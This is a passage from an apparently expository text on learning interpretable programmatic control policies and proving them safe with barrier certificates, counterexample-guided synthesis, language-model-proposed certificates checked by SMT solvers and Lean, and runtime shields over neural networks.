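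The proof also requires a convex training error, which decision trees do not have. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the tree version is a heuristic, so the theorem doesn't apply to the trees VIPER produces. Where the theorem does apply, it bounds the average loss of return but gives no guarantee for any particular state. The evidence that a VIPER tree is good comes from test runs and from separate proofs about the finished tree.

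### Random search that penalises unsafe states

If the builder knows the form of the rule, only its numbers have to be found. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues specify a "sketch", a program with gaps, that multiplies the angle by one unknown parameter and the angular velocity by another. The search runs the program rather than the teacher and scores each state the program reaches. In a safe state, the score is minus the squared difference between the program's action and the teacher's. In an unsafe state, it is a large fixed penalty, −MAX.

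The search starts with all parameters at zero. In each round it picks a random direction, tries equal small steps forwards and backwards, and moves towards whichever scored better, by an amount proportional to the difference in scores. Averaged over many random directions, this approximates moving in the direction of fastest improvement. The method doesn't need derivatives of the teacher or the environment.

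We return to the drifting system, with the teacher a = −0.7x and the sketch a = kx. We start at k = 0 and compare k = 0.1 with k = −0.1, scoring only the first two states of a run from x = 1.

| | States | Program's actions | Teacher's actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 1, 1.3 | 0.1, 0.13 | −0.7, −0.91 | −1.72 |
| k = −0.1 | 1, 1.1 | −0.1, −0.11 | −0.7, −0.77 | −0.80 |

The difference is −0.926. Zhu and colleagues' update divides this by the step of 0.1 and multiplies it by a learning rate of 0.01, which moves k to about −0.09. Further rounds move k towards −0.7. With runs of five steps, the penalty would move k in the same direction, because the program with k = 0.1 becomes unsafe at the third step and the one with k = −0.1 stays safe.

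The penalty matters most when the teacher is unsafe. An exact copy of the unsafe rule a = −0.1x would be just as unsafe, so with long enough runs and a large enough penalty, the search finds a stronger correction than the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues allow this difference because they want the program to resemble the teacher only reasonably well. But the program still needs a safety proof, because the penalty counts only the unsafe states that occur in sampled runs.

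### Searching for the structure as well as the numbers

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) leaves more of the program unspecified. The program drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Its sketch allows any number of PID controllers joined by if-then-else conditions. A PID controller adds three terms, which depend on the current error, the error accumulated over recent readings, and the latest change in the error. The search must find the conditions, the sensors and the coefficients.

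Neurally directed program search first trains a neural policy and records its actions over a lap. It then generates a pool of programs that imitate these actions and starts from the one that earns the highest reward. In each round, the current program drives a lap, and the method adds the network's actions for the states on that lap to the records, as in DAgger. It then lists programs with a similar structure, shortest first, and tunes their numerical parameters to match the network's actions. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. The method guides the search by how closely a program matches the network, because the reward for a whole lap can change erratically after a small edit to the program.

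The resulting program for acceleration uses only 2 of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and to 0.40 otherwise.

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method to test which were necessary. Without the sketch, the search ran for 12 hours without finding a program that could complete the race on either of two tracks. The same happened when the search didn't use the teacher's actions in the states the program itself reached. Without any teacher, the search found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one. So the sketch, which contained a human's knowledge of how to drive a car with PID controllers, was at least as important as the neural network.

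They also proved some properties of the programs. For example, if the engine-speed readings have changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few steps, two consecutive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. As with the steel-rolling audit, these proofs concern only the programs' outputs and do not show that the car stays on the track.

### When no program matches the teacher

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, define the representation gap as the inability of a class of programs to represent the teacher's policy. In a failed search, by contrast, the class contains a good copy of the policy but the algorithm doesn't find it. *InnateCoder* (2025) adds that a teacher whose policy the class can't represent can guide the search towards unpromising programs.

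For example, suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead. The teacher steers fully left (−1) if the car is slightly left of centre and fully right (+1) if it is slightly right, and each case occurs half the time. If the program can only steer by a constant amount, the closest imitation is a constant of 0, which has an average squared difference of 1 from the teacher's actions but hits the obstacle. A constant of −1 always passes on the left, even though its average squared difference is 2.

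*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduces PROPEL, which aims to keep the teacher close to what a program can imitate. PROPEL starts with a program and, keeping it fixed, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a neural network that adds a correction to the program's action. The sum of the two is the new teacher. PROPEL then searches for a program that imitates this teacher, as in DAgger, and repeats the cycle. Because the correction is limited, the teacher shouldn't move far from what a program can do. In the car example, PROPEL could start with a program that steers left, and the correction would improve that plan instead of mixing it with the opposite one.

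Verma and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program in the class by an amount of order

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the estimated improvement direction, ε is the error in the imitation step, and β is any systematic error in the direction. More rounds remove only the 1/T term. If ε is 0.01, for instance, the first part never falls below 0.1σ.

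The theorem assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, so averaging the actions of two policies never gives a cost above the average of their costs. The car example violates this assumption, since steering left and steering right are both safe but their average hits the obstacle. PROPEL is a sensible method, but its theorem covers an idealised case, and the evidence that it works on real tasks comes from experiments. Verma and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed earlier ways of learning programmatic policies in three continuous control tasks.

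In recent results for decision trees, the loss depends heavily on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares neural teachers with trees of size at most 1,024 on ten standard tasks.

| Task | Tree's average reward | Teacher's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| Lunar lander (discrete actions) | 233 | 149 |
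| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The last two tasks involve simulated running and walking robots with several joints, and the trees earned only about half of the teacher's reward on them. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues almost matched their teacher on half-cheetah, with a reward of 4,014 against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes and their teacher was much weaker. A larger tree might narrow the gap in the newer results, but it would make the proof harder. The lunar-lander tree scored higher than its teacher, so a teacher's score isn't always an upper limit.

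### Searching without a teacher

Searching for programs by reward alone avoids the representation gap. This search is difficult because a small edit can change a program's behaviour completely, while many other edits change nothing. In Karel, for example, "move, move" and "repeat twice: move" are different programs with identical behaviour.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduce LEAPS in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. They generated 50,000 random Karel programs and used 35,000 of them to train two networks, one that turns a program into a list of numbers and another that turns the list back into a program. The networks are trained together to reproduce the program's text and its behaviour, so programs that behave alike should have similar numbers. To solve a task, LEAPS samples many lists, decodes them into programs, runs these, and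 moves its sampling towards the lists whose programs earned the highest rewards. It uses the same two networks for every task in the language.

In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) tested whether the map was necessary. Their hill-climbing search starts with a random program and produces 250 variants, each made by replacing one randomly chosen part with new code generated from the language's grammar. If the best variant is better than the current program, the search continues from that variant. Otherwise, it restarts from a new random program. With a budget of one million program evaluations, the search matched or outperformed LEAPS and a successor on all ten Karel tasks.

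They also ran the same hill-climbing algorithm in both spaces from 10,000 random starts. It was more likely to get stuck on the learned map, even though neighbouring programs behaved about as similarly in one space as in the other. In one task, the robot must pick up a marker to open a door and then reach a goal. The map contained programs that got past the first stage, but the searches did not find them. Anyone who proposes a learned program space should therefore compare it with direct search.

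Newer methods try to waste fewer evaluations. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) searches over program variants that behave differently, rather than ones that may differ only in their code. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) treats writing a program as a reinforcement learning task and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do it. The resulting grid-world programs are competitive with those of a leading method and take far fewer samples to find. *DiPRL* (2026) reports strong policies even in a simple language whose only control structure is if-else.

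Language models can also write the programs directly, as in the steel-rolling study. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model writes one Python policy that several agents all run. The system checks the code's syntax tree, tries a short run, and returns the program to the model if either check fails. If the program passes, the system evaluates it in full and gives the model feedback for the next version. These programs can call ready-made functions, such as one that finds the shortest path across a grid, so a few lines can do the work of a very large decision tree.

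Language models are worse at choosing numbers than at writing program structure. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) argues that having the model guess the numbers as it writes the code is inefficient and often gives poor controllers, so it adds a numerical search inside the synthesis loop. *Code to Control* (2026) also has the model write the structure and an optimiser set the parameters. This is close to the 2018 method for TORCS, except that a language model now writes the sketch, which previously required a human expert.

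A proof is harder to obtain for such programs, because unrestricted Python allows far more than a checker can reliably translate. The steel-rolling audit ran into this problem even with short functions. A builder who needs a proof can tell the language model to use only a small language that the checker supports, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that getting the model to comply remains a core limitation of one such method, LLM-GS. Programs that break the rules are at least easy to detect and reject automatically before verification.

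## Proving the program safe and repairing it from counterexamples

The searches in the previous section produce a program that behaves well in sampled runs. To prove it safe from every permitted starting state, a builder needs an inductive invariant. When states are continuous, the invariant is usually described as the set of states where a real-valued function E is zero or less. Control engineers call a suitable E a barrier certificate.

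### Three conditions on one function

Zhu and colleagues require that:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E(s') ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s'.

Every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … begins at a starting state, so E(s₀) ≤ 0. No step increases E, so E stays at most zero throughout the run. Every unsafe state has a positive E, so no run reaches one.

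For the drifting system under the proportional policy, where x' = 0.5x, the function E = x² − 1 works. It is at most zero on the starting states, |x| ≤ 1, and at least 3 on the unsafe states, |x| ≥ 2. A step changes it by 0.25x² − x² = −0.75x², which is never positive.

The no-increase condition is stricter than safety requires. With a disturbance d of up to 0.5 in either direction, |x| ≤ 1 is still an inductive invariant of x' = 0.5x + d. But x² − 1 fails the condition, because a disturbance of 0.5 at x = 0 raises it from −1 to −0.75. No other polynomial can prove safety under this condition either. Over several steps, disturbances can carry the state from any point strictly between −1 and 1 to any other, so a function that never increases must have the same value at all these points. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot be positive on the unsafe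 states and at most zero on the starting states.

A weaker condition is enough: E(s') ≤ λE(s) for some multiplier λ ≥ 0. If E(s) is at most zero, so is λE(s), and the proof goes through as before. With E = x² − 1 and λ = 0.5, the difference between the two sides is

0.5E(x) − E(x') = 0.25x² − xd − d² + 0.5

The difference equals 0.25(x − 1)² at d = 0.5 and 0.25(x + 1)² at d = −0.5. For any disturbance in between, it is at least the smaller of these two values, so it is never negative.

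For systems that move continuously, the corresponding no-increase condition is that the rate of change of E along the motion is never positive.

### Turning the search into sums of squares

To find E automatically, a builder picks a template, usually a polynomial with every term up to some degree, and leaves the coefficients unknown. Each condition then requires a polynomial to be non-negative, either everywhere or on a given set. Non-negativity is hard to check in general, but easy if the polynomial is a sum of squares, because squares are never negative.

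Take the template E = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² for the undisturbed drifting system. The no-increase condition requires

E(x) − E(0.5x) = 0.5c₁x + 0.75c₂x² ≥ 0

Near x = 0 the linear term dominates and is negative on one side, so c₁ must be zero. What remains is a square multiplied by 0.75c₂, so c₂ must not be negative. The other two conditions apply only on the starting set and the unsafe set. To use that, we rewrite E with the expressions that define those sets:

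−E = (−c₀ − c₂) + c₂(1 − x²)

E = (c₀ + 4c₂) + c₂(x² − 4)

On the starting states, 1 − x² is non-negative, so E is at most zero if c₀ ≤ −c₂. On the unsafe states, x² − 4 is non-negative, so E is positive if c₀ > −4c₂. With c₂ = 1, both conditions hold when −4 < c₀ ≤ −1. The invariant can therefore be any interval |x| ≤ b with 1 ≤ b < 2.

With more variables, solvers use matrices to check whether a polynomial is a sum of squares. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) describes the standard method. Let m be the list of all products of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as mᵀWm, where W is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. For 0.25(x − 1)², the list is (1, x) and W has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. Finding W is a semidefinite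 program, a kind of optimisation problem that has efficient solvers.

This works well as long as no unknown is multiplied by another. In the condition E(s') ≤ λE(s), an unknown λ multiplies the unknown coefficients of E, which makes the problem "bilinear", and Ren and Zhao note that this is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is to fix λ in advance, which can exclude valid certificates. Zhu and colleagues' condition amounts to fixing λ = 1. They also use it for systems with disturbances, but in the disturbed drifting system it rules out every polynomial certificate, whereas λ = 0.5 allows x² − 1.

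A sum-of-squares search can also miss certificates because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. More seriously, the solvers use rounded arithmetic and may accept a certificate that is slightly wrong. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven certificates that an earlier tool had accepted with a numerical sum-of-squares solver, and only three met the exact conditions. These certificates were for stability rather than safety, but the arithmetic is the same. A builder should therefore recheck the final polynomial with an exact method.

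### The counterexample-guided loop

One program and one polynomial may not cover every permitted start. Zhu and colleagues' loop therefore builds the policy in pieces, each with its own proof:

1. Check whether the invariants found so far contain every permitted start. If they do, stop. (At the beginning there are none.)
2. Otherwise, pick a start s₀ that lies outside all of them.
3. Draw a box around s₀, with a radius r equal to the diameter of the whole starting set. At this size the box contains every start.
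4. Use the random search from the previous section to find a program that imitates the teacher on runs from starts in the box.
5. Look for a polynomial E that proves this program safe from those starts.
6. If the solver finds none, halve r and go back to step 4. If it finds one, store the program with its invariant and go back to step 1.

Z3 does the check in step 1, and a numerical solver called Mosek looks for the polynomials. An invariant is often larger than the box that led to it, so a few pieces can cover a large starting set.

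Zhu and colleagues use "counterexample" for s₀, a starting state that they have not yet proved safe. Their loop keeps the pieces of the program already proved safe and adds another. In toy Pong, by contrast, Z3 found a real failure, and Bastani and colleagues changed the tree to remove it.

The loop succeeded on all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes on each. The systems had between 2 and 18 variables. Eleven needed only one piece, the quadcopter needed two, the pendulum three, and the cart-pole and a four-car platoon four each. Tight limits make extra pieces more likely. The pendulum needed only one linear rule with unsafe limits of 90°, but three with an angle limit of 23°, and the multiplier on the angle in those three ranged from −17.3 to −25.8.

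### Why the joined program is safe

The finished policy tests the invariants in order and uses the program that belongs to the first one containing the current state:

if E₁(s) ≤ 0, use program 1; otherwise, if E₂(s) ≤ 0, use program 2; and so on.

If no invariant contains the current state, the policy aborts. To prove that this never happens and that the policy is safe, we show that the union of the invariants is an inductive invariant. The union contains every initial state, because the loop stops only when this is true. It contains no unsafe state, because none of the individual invariants does. For any state in the union, the policy uses program i, where i is the index of the first invariant that contains the state. Program i cannot increase Eᵢ, so the next state is also in invariant i and therefore in the union.

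The same argument limits how often the policy can switch. The next state is in invariant i, so the first invariant that contains it has number i or lower. Since the number in use never goes up, the policy cannot switch back and forth between two rules, and a policy with k pieces switches at most k − 1 times in a run.

### Two programs for the Duffing oscillator

The Duffing oscillator has a position x and a velocity y, and it obeys

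dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

Runs start with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2, and a state is unsafe if |x| or |y| exceeds 5. Zhu and colleagues' loop first picked the start (−0.46, −0.36) and, after shrinking the box, proved a program that we will call A:

a = 0.39x − 1.41y

E_A = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

The check in step 1 then found that (2.249, 2) was not covered, and the loop produced program B:

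a = 0.88x − 2.34y

E_B = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

Evaluating both polynomials at the counterexample and at the corners of the starting set shows how they divide the work.

| Start (x, y) | E_A | E_B | Program used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | +1,129 | −164 | B |
| (2.5, 2) | +1,678 | −7 | B |
| (2.5, −2) | +561 | −105 | B |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | +105 | A |
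| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | +213 | A |

Invariant A covers the left corners, and invariant B covers the right ones. Program B moves the system from the counterexample to about (2.269, 1.825) in 0.01 seconds, lowering E_B from −164 to −181.

The printed coefficients are rounded to one decimal place and are not reliable as a certificate. At the unsafe state (0, −40), E_A should be positive, but the printed version gives about −17,000. Adding 0.02y⁴ would correct this at x = 0, and rounding to one decimal place would remove a term that small.

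An energy function can test Zhu and colleagues' claim that neither program is safe from every start by itself. Under program B, the equation for the velocity becomes dy/dt = −2.94y − 0.12x − x³. Define

V = y²/2 + 0.06x² + x⁴/4

Along any run of Program B, V changes at the rate −2.94y², so it never increases. Its maximum over the permitted starts is 12.14, at the corners. V is above 12.5 wherever |y| > 5 and above 150 wherever |x| > 5. Program B alone is therefore safe from every permitted start, and V − 12.3 is a barrier certificate for it, with the same degree as the polynomials in the search. Program A is also safe from the counterexample (2.249, 2). Its energy function, which has 0.305x² in place of 0.06x², starts at 9.94 and never increases, while its value at any unsafe state is at least 12.5.

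These proofs use the continuous equation with an action that updates continuously. In the step-by-step approximation that Zhu and colleagues checked, V rises very slightly whenever y = 0, so a solver could not have accepted exactly this function. But the danger that the second program was meant to remove does not exist in the equation they started from, although the loop needed that program to complete its proof.

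### When the loop does not finish

A failed search for E therefore does not show that a program is unsafe. The template may be too simple. In the drifting system, for example, the proportional policy is safe, but no straight line can be positive at both −2 and 2 and zero or less between them. The sum-of-squares method may also miss a polynomial that meets the conditions, or the solver may run out of time. Only a run that reaches an unsafe state proves a program unsafe, so a builder should also search for such a run, as König and colleagues did.

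The loop may also run forever. Suppose the motor in the drifting system can push by at most 0.1. From x = 0.6, even the strongest push moves the system to 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.62, and the drift keeps growing. No program is safe from this start, so the loop would keep halving the box without finding a proof. The same thing happens if a safe program exists but lies outside the sketch, or if its certificate lies outside the template. Even if every attempt succeeds, a finite number of pieces may not cover all the starts.

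No algorithm can avoid this problem completely. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) point out in *BarrierBench* that safety verification is undecidable even for systems that move at a constant velocity within each region of the state space. A method whose answers are always correct must therefore fail to answer in some cases. In practice, the builder sets a time limit and, if the loop reaches it, tries a richer template or sketch, or a smaller set of starting states.

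### Choosing the degree of the polynomial

Zhu and colleagues used degree 4 for most of their experiments and also tried degrees 2, 4 and 8 on three systems. In the table below, the number of coefficients is the number of possible terms, and "none" means they found no adequate invariant within two hours.

| System | Variables | Degree | Coefficients | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 6 | None |
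| | | 4 | 15 | 22.6 s |
| | | 8 | 45 | 23.6 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 15 | None |
| | | 4 | 70 | 24 s |
| | | 8 | 495 | 25.1 s |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 2 | 153 | 172.9 s |
| | | 4 | 4,845 | 540.2 s |
| | | 8 | 735,471 | None |

The pendulum's failure at degree 2 and the platoon's at degree 8 probably have different causes. The pendulum template has only six coefficients, which can't overload a solver, so probably no quadratic separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. For the platoon, a quadratic is enough, and the degree-8 template is too large to handle. It makes sense to start with a low degree and raise it only after a failure, especially for systems with many variables. Even when a low degree works, a higher one can be worth using because the invariant is usually larger and leaves a shielded network more freedom.

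### Certificates proposed by language models

Proposing barrier certificates is a good task for a language model paired with a reliable checker, because certificates are hard to find but relatively easy to check, and a bad proposal only wastes time.

Ren and Zhao fine-tuned a language model to write barrier certificates for continuous systems. Once the model has written the certificate E, the only unknowns are in the multipliers, so the bilinear problem becomes a linear one that a solver can handle quickly. They had no large collection of solved examples to train on, so they worked backwards from the certificate. They generated a random polynomial and constructed a system that always moves downhill on it, with an added swirling motion along its contours. Then they placed the starting states around the polynomial's lowest point and the unsafe states around high points on the edge. They report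 that the method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical search. The training examples are correct by construction, but real machines are not designed around a known certificate, so success on engineering systems is the more important test.

Taheri and colleagues used general-purpose language models without fine-tuning. Their benchmark has 100 systems with up to eight variables, and in 68 of them the model must write a controller as well as a certificate. A retrieval step looks for a similar solved system, and the model then proposes a function. The process tests this function on 5,000 sampled states before passing it to Z3 or another SMT solver, which looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. If it finds one, the model receives that state as feedback and tries again. Claude Sonnet 4 solved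 41 systems with a single prompt and 90 with the full process, while ChatGPT-4o solved 17 and 46.

These figures flatter the method because many of the systems are easy. One of the examples that Taheri and colleagues present has the transitions

x₁' = x₁ + 0.01(−100x₁ − x₂)

x₂' = x₂ + 0.01(x₁ − 100x₂)

These simplify to x₁' = −0.01x₂ and x₂' = 0.01x₁, so every step brings the state 100 times closer to the origin, and almost any bowl-shaped function that separates the starting states from the unsafe set is sufficient. When Cao and colleagues selected systems for a harder benchmark, they rejected 68 of these 100, mostly because the controller cancelled the difficult terms or because some variables had no effect on the others. They rejected all nine systems with five or more variables. The checker replaces some functions with Taylor approximations, so those proofs still need a bound on the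 approximation error.

In *The 4/δ Bound* (2025), a paper on software verification, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues model loops of this kind as four stages. They correctly calculate that if each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and δ is greater than zero, the expected number of attempts is 4/δ, or about 13 for δ = 0.3. They claim that this solves the problem of termination, but if no certificate exists, or the model never writes one that works, δ is zero and the loop runs forever. Their 90,000 trials were simulations with δ between 0.1 and 0.9, so they could not test the assumption that δ is greater than zero.

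Cao and colleagues published the strongest results in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. SMT solvers check most of the conditions, and Lean checks the rest. Lean is a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a written proof. The language model also writes these proofs, but it can't change the statement it has to prove, and the system rejects any proof with a gap or an unapproved assumption. The benchmark has 105 systems: 80 from earlier publications, 11 harder variants of published systems, and 14 new ones with five to ten variables. In the table, the one-proposal row counts the successful runs of the full system that needed no feedback.

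| Method | Published (80) | Variants (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| SMT solvers and Lean | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

Some of these tasks concern stability or other properties. On the 54 safety tasks, the full system succeeded 45 times.

One of the safety tasks shows why both SMT solvers and Lean are useful. The system has two variables, and its equations include the cosine of x₁. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and, in the sign convention used here, the function E = x₁² + x₂² − 1. SMT solvers quickly confirmed that E has the right sign on the starting states and on the unsafe states, and that the controller's actions stay within their limits. The remaining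 condition was that E falls wherever E = 0, which is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The only suitable solver timed out on the cosine, but the language model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. On the circle, the controller reduces E at a rate of at least 1, the other polynomial terms add at most 0.7, and the cosine term never increases E. E therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3, and the proof needs no Taylor approximation.

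Of the 81 verified certificates, 41 were for polynomial systems and 40 were for systems with other functions, such as sines and cosines. SMT solvers on their own could check all 41 polynomial certificates, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean on its own could check 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes on average. Another 24 systems remained unsolved, usually because time ran out during a Lean proof or before the model had written a usable proposal. Cao and colleagues confirmed a state that broke one of the conditions in only three of these runs.

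## What the verified program costs, and running the network behind it

The loop in the previous section produces a program and an inductive invariant that proves the program safe. The builder still has the neural teacher, which usually performs better but has no safety proof. The builder can either deploy the program and discard the network, or let the network act and switch to the program whenever the network would leave the proved region.

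### Why the proof does not cover the network

The proof for the proportional policy, a = −0.7x, covers only that policy's actions. Suppose a network gives the same actions except when x is between 0.90 and 0.91, where it outputs +1. It differs from the program on half a percent of the permitted starts, so comparing their actions on a few hundred random states could easily miss the difference. But from x = 0.905 the network moves the system to 1.2 × 0.905 + 1 = 2.086, which is unsafe.

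A network whose action is always within 0.5 of the program's would also be safe, because the set |x| ≤ 1 remains an inductive invariant under any disturbance of up to 0.5. But proving that bound for every state in the set requires analysing the network. A shield avoids this by checking each action when the network outputs it.

### How the shield works

The shield that Zhu and colleagues built does the following at every step:

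1. Use the environment model to predict the state that the network's proposed action would lead to.
2. If that state is in the invariant, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

The safety proof is another induction. The run starts inside the invariant, and every step keeps it there. The shield allows the network's action only after checking that the next state is inside the invariant. Otherwise the program acts, and the earlier proof shows that its action keeps the system inside. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers. If the program has several pieces, the shield checks whether the next state is in any of their invariants. The network can then move the system back and forth between pieces, so the earlier limit on the number of switches no longer holds, but the safety proof still does.

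Without a shield, a network that has learned the bad rule a = −0.1x makes the drift grow by a tenth at each step, and a run from 0.8 becomes unsafe at the tenth step. With the shield, the run goes from 0.8 to 0.88 and then 0.968. The network's next action would lead to 1.065, so the program acts instead and brings x down to 0.484. Then the network takes over and the drift grows again. The run stays between 0.45 and 1 forever. This kind of shield guarantees safety but not progress towards the goal. Here the run never reaches |x| ≤ 0.1, which the program alone would reach from 0.8 in three steps.

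The proof also depends on the prediction. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm checks only one predicted state, so it can accept a network action that removes the program's margin for disturbances. Under the program, the larger invariant |x| < 2 holds for disturbances of up to 1. But a network action with a predicted next state of 1.9 passes the check, and a disturbance of only 0.1 then makes the system unsafe. The shield should instead check every state that a disturbance could produce. If disturbances can be as large as 0.5, it should accept an action only when the predicted state is below 1.5 in size. The program's own actions always pass this stricter test because they halve x, which gives a predicted state below 1 in size.

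### The benchmark of 2019

Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps on each. They measured performance by the average number of steps a system needs to settle into a steady state, so fewer is better.

| System | Variables | Failures of the bare network | Interventions by the shield | Added running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
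|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.37% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.63% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.92% | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.71% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Blood glucose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.23% | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
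| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

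The program alone was slower than the shielded network on all 15 systems. The median difference is about a third, but it varies a lot. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the shielded network settles CartPole in 6.8 seconds and the program in 19.1. On the self-driving car, the program takes three and a half times as long. Zhu and colleagues list the oscillator as a third case where the program takes at least twice as long, but the ratio from their own figures is 1.6. The third case should be data-centre cooling, where the ratio is 2.7.

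Keeping the network behind a shield adds some computing time. On the pendulum, the bare network became unsafe in 60 of the 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented all of these failures by stepping in 65 times in five million decisions. The running time still rose by almost 10%, because the shield has to predict a state and evaluate its polynomials at every step. In the first seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never acted. The shield added between 2% and 9% to the running time there, and in return it provided a safety proof about the model, which the test runs alone could not.

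### Why interventions can far outnumber failures

The pendulum had about one intervention per failure, the 8-car platoon had 27, CartPole had 38, and the oscillator had more than 250.

One reason is that a bad network repeats its mistakes. In the drifting system, a run of 5,000 steps under a = −0.1x counts as one failure without a shield. With the shield, the program has to act about once every eight steps, or some 600 times. In the 8-car platoon, the network likewise proposed another unsafe action on the step after a correction, and the program had to act several times before the cars reached a region the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues report that every state in which this shield intervened was unsafe.

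Another reason is that a state outside the invariant can still be safe. If the invariant is |x| ≤ 1, the shield blocks a move to 1.3 even when the network would have returned safely from there. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, so roughly 24,000 did not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for unsafe states in the search for the program, which made safety count for more than resemblance to the network.

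A polynomial of higher degree can reduce the number of interventions. In a separate test, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut the interventions on the pendulum from 40,542 to 30,787 and raised the added running time only from 7.8% to 8.8%. On the self-driving car, the same change removed just 4% of the interventions, and the added time went from 7% to 27%. (These counts are far above those in the main table, so the two tests must have differed in more than the degree.)

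### Rebuilding only the shield

A change in the environment or the specification can make a trained network unsafe. Zhu and colleagues keep the network and build a new program and invariant for the new conditions. Under the original 90° limits, their pendulum shield never intervened. When they tightened the limits to 30°, the network violated them 41 times in 1,000 runs, and a new shield prevented all 41 violations with 414 interventions.

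They then took larger networks, which needed at least 1,500 seconds to train, and changed the systems themselves.

| Change | Failures of the bare network | Time to build the new shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

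Building a shield was about three to six times faster than training a network, and a retrained network would still have had no proof. The obstacle test shows the limits of the method, because the network had never learned to avoid the obstacle and the shield had to override about 2% of all decisions. Zhu and colleagues give no settling times for these tests, so the effect on performance is unknown.

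Someone also has to notice the change and measure it. If the pendulum gains 0.3 kg and nobody updates the model, the old shield predicts the wrong next state, and the program it falls back on was verified only for the original mass.

### Shields built on learned models

Recent work tries to relax the need for an exact model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) covers environments with a finite number of safety-relevant states, where the next state is random and its probabilities are unknown. The shield tracks the probability of failure it may still allow and blocks choices that could exceed it.

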